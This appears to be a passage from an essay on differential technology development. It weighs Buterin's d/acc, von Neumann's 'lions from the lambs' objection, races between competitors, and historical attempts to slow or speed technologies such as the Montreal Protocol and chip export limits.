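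The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They add in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* that the approach may still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same proposal under a new name.

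### The case for favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. According to the forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology*, he puts more emphasis than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence.

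Buterin argues that defence protects freedom as well as lives. When attacking is easy, people may accept a powerful ruler in return for safety. They can manage with less control from above if they can defend themselves easily. He thinks Switzerland's mountains, together with clever politics, helped it survive with an unusually decentralized government. If people can make vaccines quickly and clean the air in buildings, governments have less reason to restrict movement during a pandemic.

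This is a promising answer to Bostrom's argument that a vulnerable world may need worldwide surveillance, but it depends on finding defences that work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them because they would have to stop every weapon of mass destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, since developing a cure usually takes longer than making and releasing a new pathogen. Partial success would still be valuable. If there were five equally dangerous kinds of weapon, good defences against four would remove most of the danger, though people would still need some other way to deal with the fifth.

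Buterin finds a different objection most compelling. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to build the defences, so people also have to slow the dangerous work. In *d/acc* (2025), he suggests making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including those who own poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips could be built to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week.

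Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary disasters, but it is weak protection against extinction because nobody would survive to sue. The temporary cut in computing power addresses the risk of extinction more directly. It also requires the central control that Buterin hoped to avoid, though he would limit that control to industrial hardware and divide it among several bodies.

### "The lions from the lambs"

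The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that people could sort technologies in this way. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), he argued that the parts of science and technology are so interdependent that stopping the harmful ones would eventually require stopping everything. Useful and harmful techniques are so close together, he wrote, that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Military secrecy had kept some knowledge apart for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

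The post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes von Neumann, who offered no general solution but advised relying on a long series of "small, correct decisions".

Clancy replies that a delay of several years could be quite valuable if AI may soon transform society. The example of the weapon and the defence supports him, since delaying the weapon by ten years cuts the risk from 24 to 16 per cent. Similarly, Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

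Von Neumann's point about interdependence is harder to answer. If the weapon and the defence come from the same research, delaying one delays the other, and the gap between them stays the same. Differential development works only if some research helps the defence more than the weapon. Research on air filters probably does, but a detailed study of how viruses evade vaccines may not.

Even a purely protective device can make war more likely. Nielsen's example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States. A country with a working shield has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to attack. Its rival may also act before the shield is ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that a leading military power might strike before its rivals could protect themselves with future defences.

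People also disagree about what counts as protection. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless people design it very differently. Some people see deliberately altering the climate as a way to limit global warming, while others see it as a danger in itself. Protecting one group sometimes harms another. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the examples of large cars, which put people in smaller cars at greater risk, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land.

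Anders Sandberg, one of Sandbrink's co-authors, suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that if people had developed space rockets before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements on other planets by the time nuclear war became possible. But the first countries with nuclear weapons would also have had long-range missiles to carry them. Even with hindsight, it is not clear that this order would have been safer.

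### How much foresight is enough

Predicting how research will be used is harder still. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no important use for the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Steady trends also make prediction easier. For example, the falling cost of reading DNA suggests that it will eventually be almost impossible for people to keep their genes private.

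In the example, funders lower the risk on average if they choose correctly slightly more than half the time. Bringing the defence forward by ten years lowers the risk by about 7 percentage points, and bringing the weapon forward by mistake raises it by about the same amount. Being right slightly more than half the time is a low standard, but people who fund a technology usually have motives for believing the best about it, and some may not meet it. A map of future technologies, like the one Ćirković proposes, could improve their guesses.

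### Competition

Companies and governments may develop a technology even when they know it is dangerous. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how competitors rush to use such technologies because they expect someone else to get the benefits if they wait. Delaying a technology therefore requires cooperation from nearly everyone who could develop it.

Developing a protective technology may need only one willing funder. Sandberg calls this the positive side of the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders each have an 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful vaccine project, the chance that at least one will support it is 89 per cent. This is a good practical reason to put more effort into speeding up protective technologies than into slowing down dangerous ones. But one optimistic funder is also enough to start a harmful project that looks protective.

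Defences may still lag behind offensive capabilities if money and talent go mainly to offence, or if progress is too fast for anyone to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that, by speeding up AI research, AI could produce offensive capabilities before the defences against them. Institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, so they could fall further behind even if researchers invented the defences in time.

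### What has happened when people tried

Sandberg has collected many attempts to restrict technologies. Some failed badly, and none of the bans was watertight.

| Restriction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against hostile changes to the weather and environment | 1977 | Militarily useful weather control still does not exist |
| American limits on exporting strong encryption | 1990s | Largely failed, because software crosses borders easily |
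| Protocol against blinding laser weapons | Agreed in 1995, in force from 1998 | Countries have largely respected it, but weapons that dazzle people may partly get around it |
| American ban on federal money for research that destroys human embryos | 1996 | Private and state money kept the research going |

He concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply in many places and have strong reasons to want it.

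The successes are therefore weak evidence that people could delay an engineered virus. The treaty on weather control banned something that had never worked well, and Sandberg reports little interest in blinding lasers. Machinery for making advanced computer chips is a better example of delaying something people badly want. Few technologies depend as heavily on one company as this one does on the Dutch firm ASML, which has almost no competition in the most advanced machines. The United States was therefore able to limit China's access by pressuring ASML in 2018. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2024, and Nielsen thought a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

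There is better evidence that people can speed technologies up. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goals forward by at least a decade, though rivalry between countries gave both enormous budgets. Solar power is a more useful precedent. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time total sales have doubled. Ten doublings, or a roughly thousandfold increase in total sales, would cut the price by almost nine-tenths. Buterin stresses that this was not inevitable, since governments and companies paid for research and early panels, partly out of concern about the climate.

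Restrictions can also speed up the development of substitutes. Rich countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs, which were damaging the ozone layer. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* compares possible replacements for CFCs with chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. After the agreement, patents on the replacements rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. This counts against the common belief that companies already had good replacements ready. According to a summary of the same research, production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade.

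The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence that governments can change the order in which technologies develop, and that slowing a harmful one can help speed up its replacement. It is much weaker evidence about existential risk. CFCs were in wide use before their replacements were, and humanity had time to recover because the damage built up slowly. A weapon that could kill everyone within weeks would leave no time for a similar treaty.

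Adding safety measures late can also fail because people resist them. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Many officers resented the locks, so installation took years, and by one account the military may have set the codes to all zeros.

Quantum-safe encryption is one of the few protections people started building well before the danger arrived. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in common use, so the American National Security Agency, Google and others have been working to replace it in time. Their success will depend on how quickly everyone else adopts the new methods. Even then, a spy who has stored copies of old messages could read them once such a computer exists.
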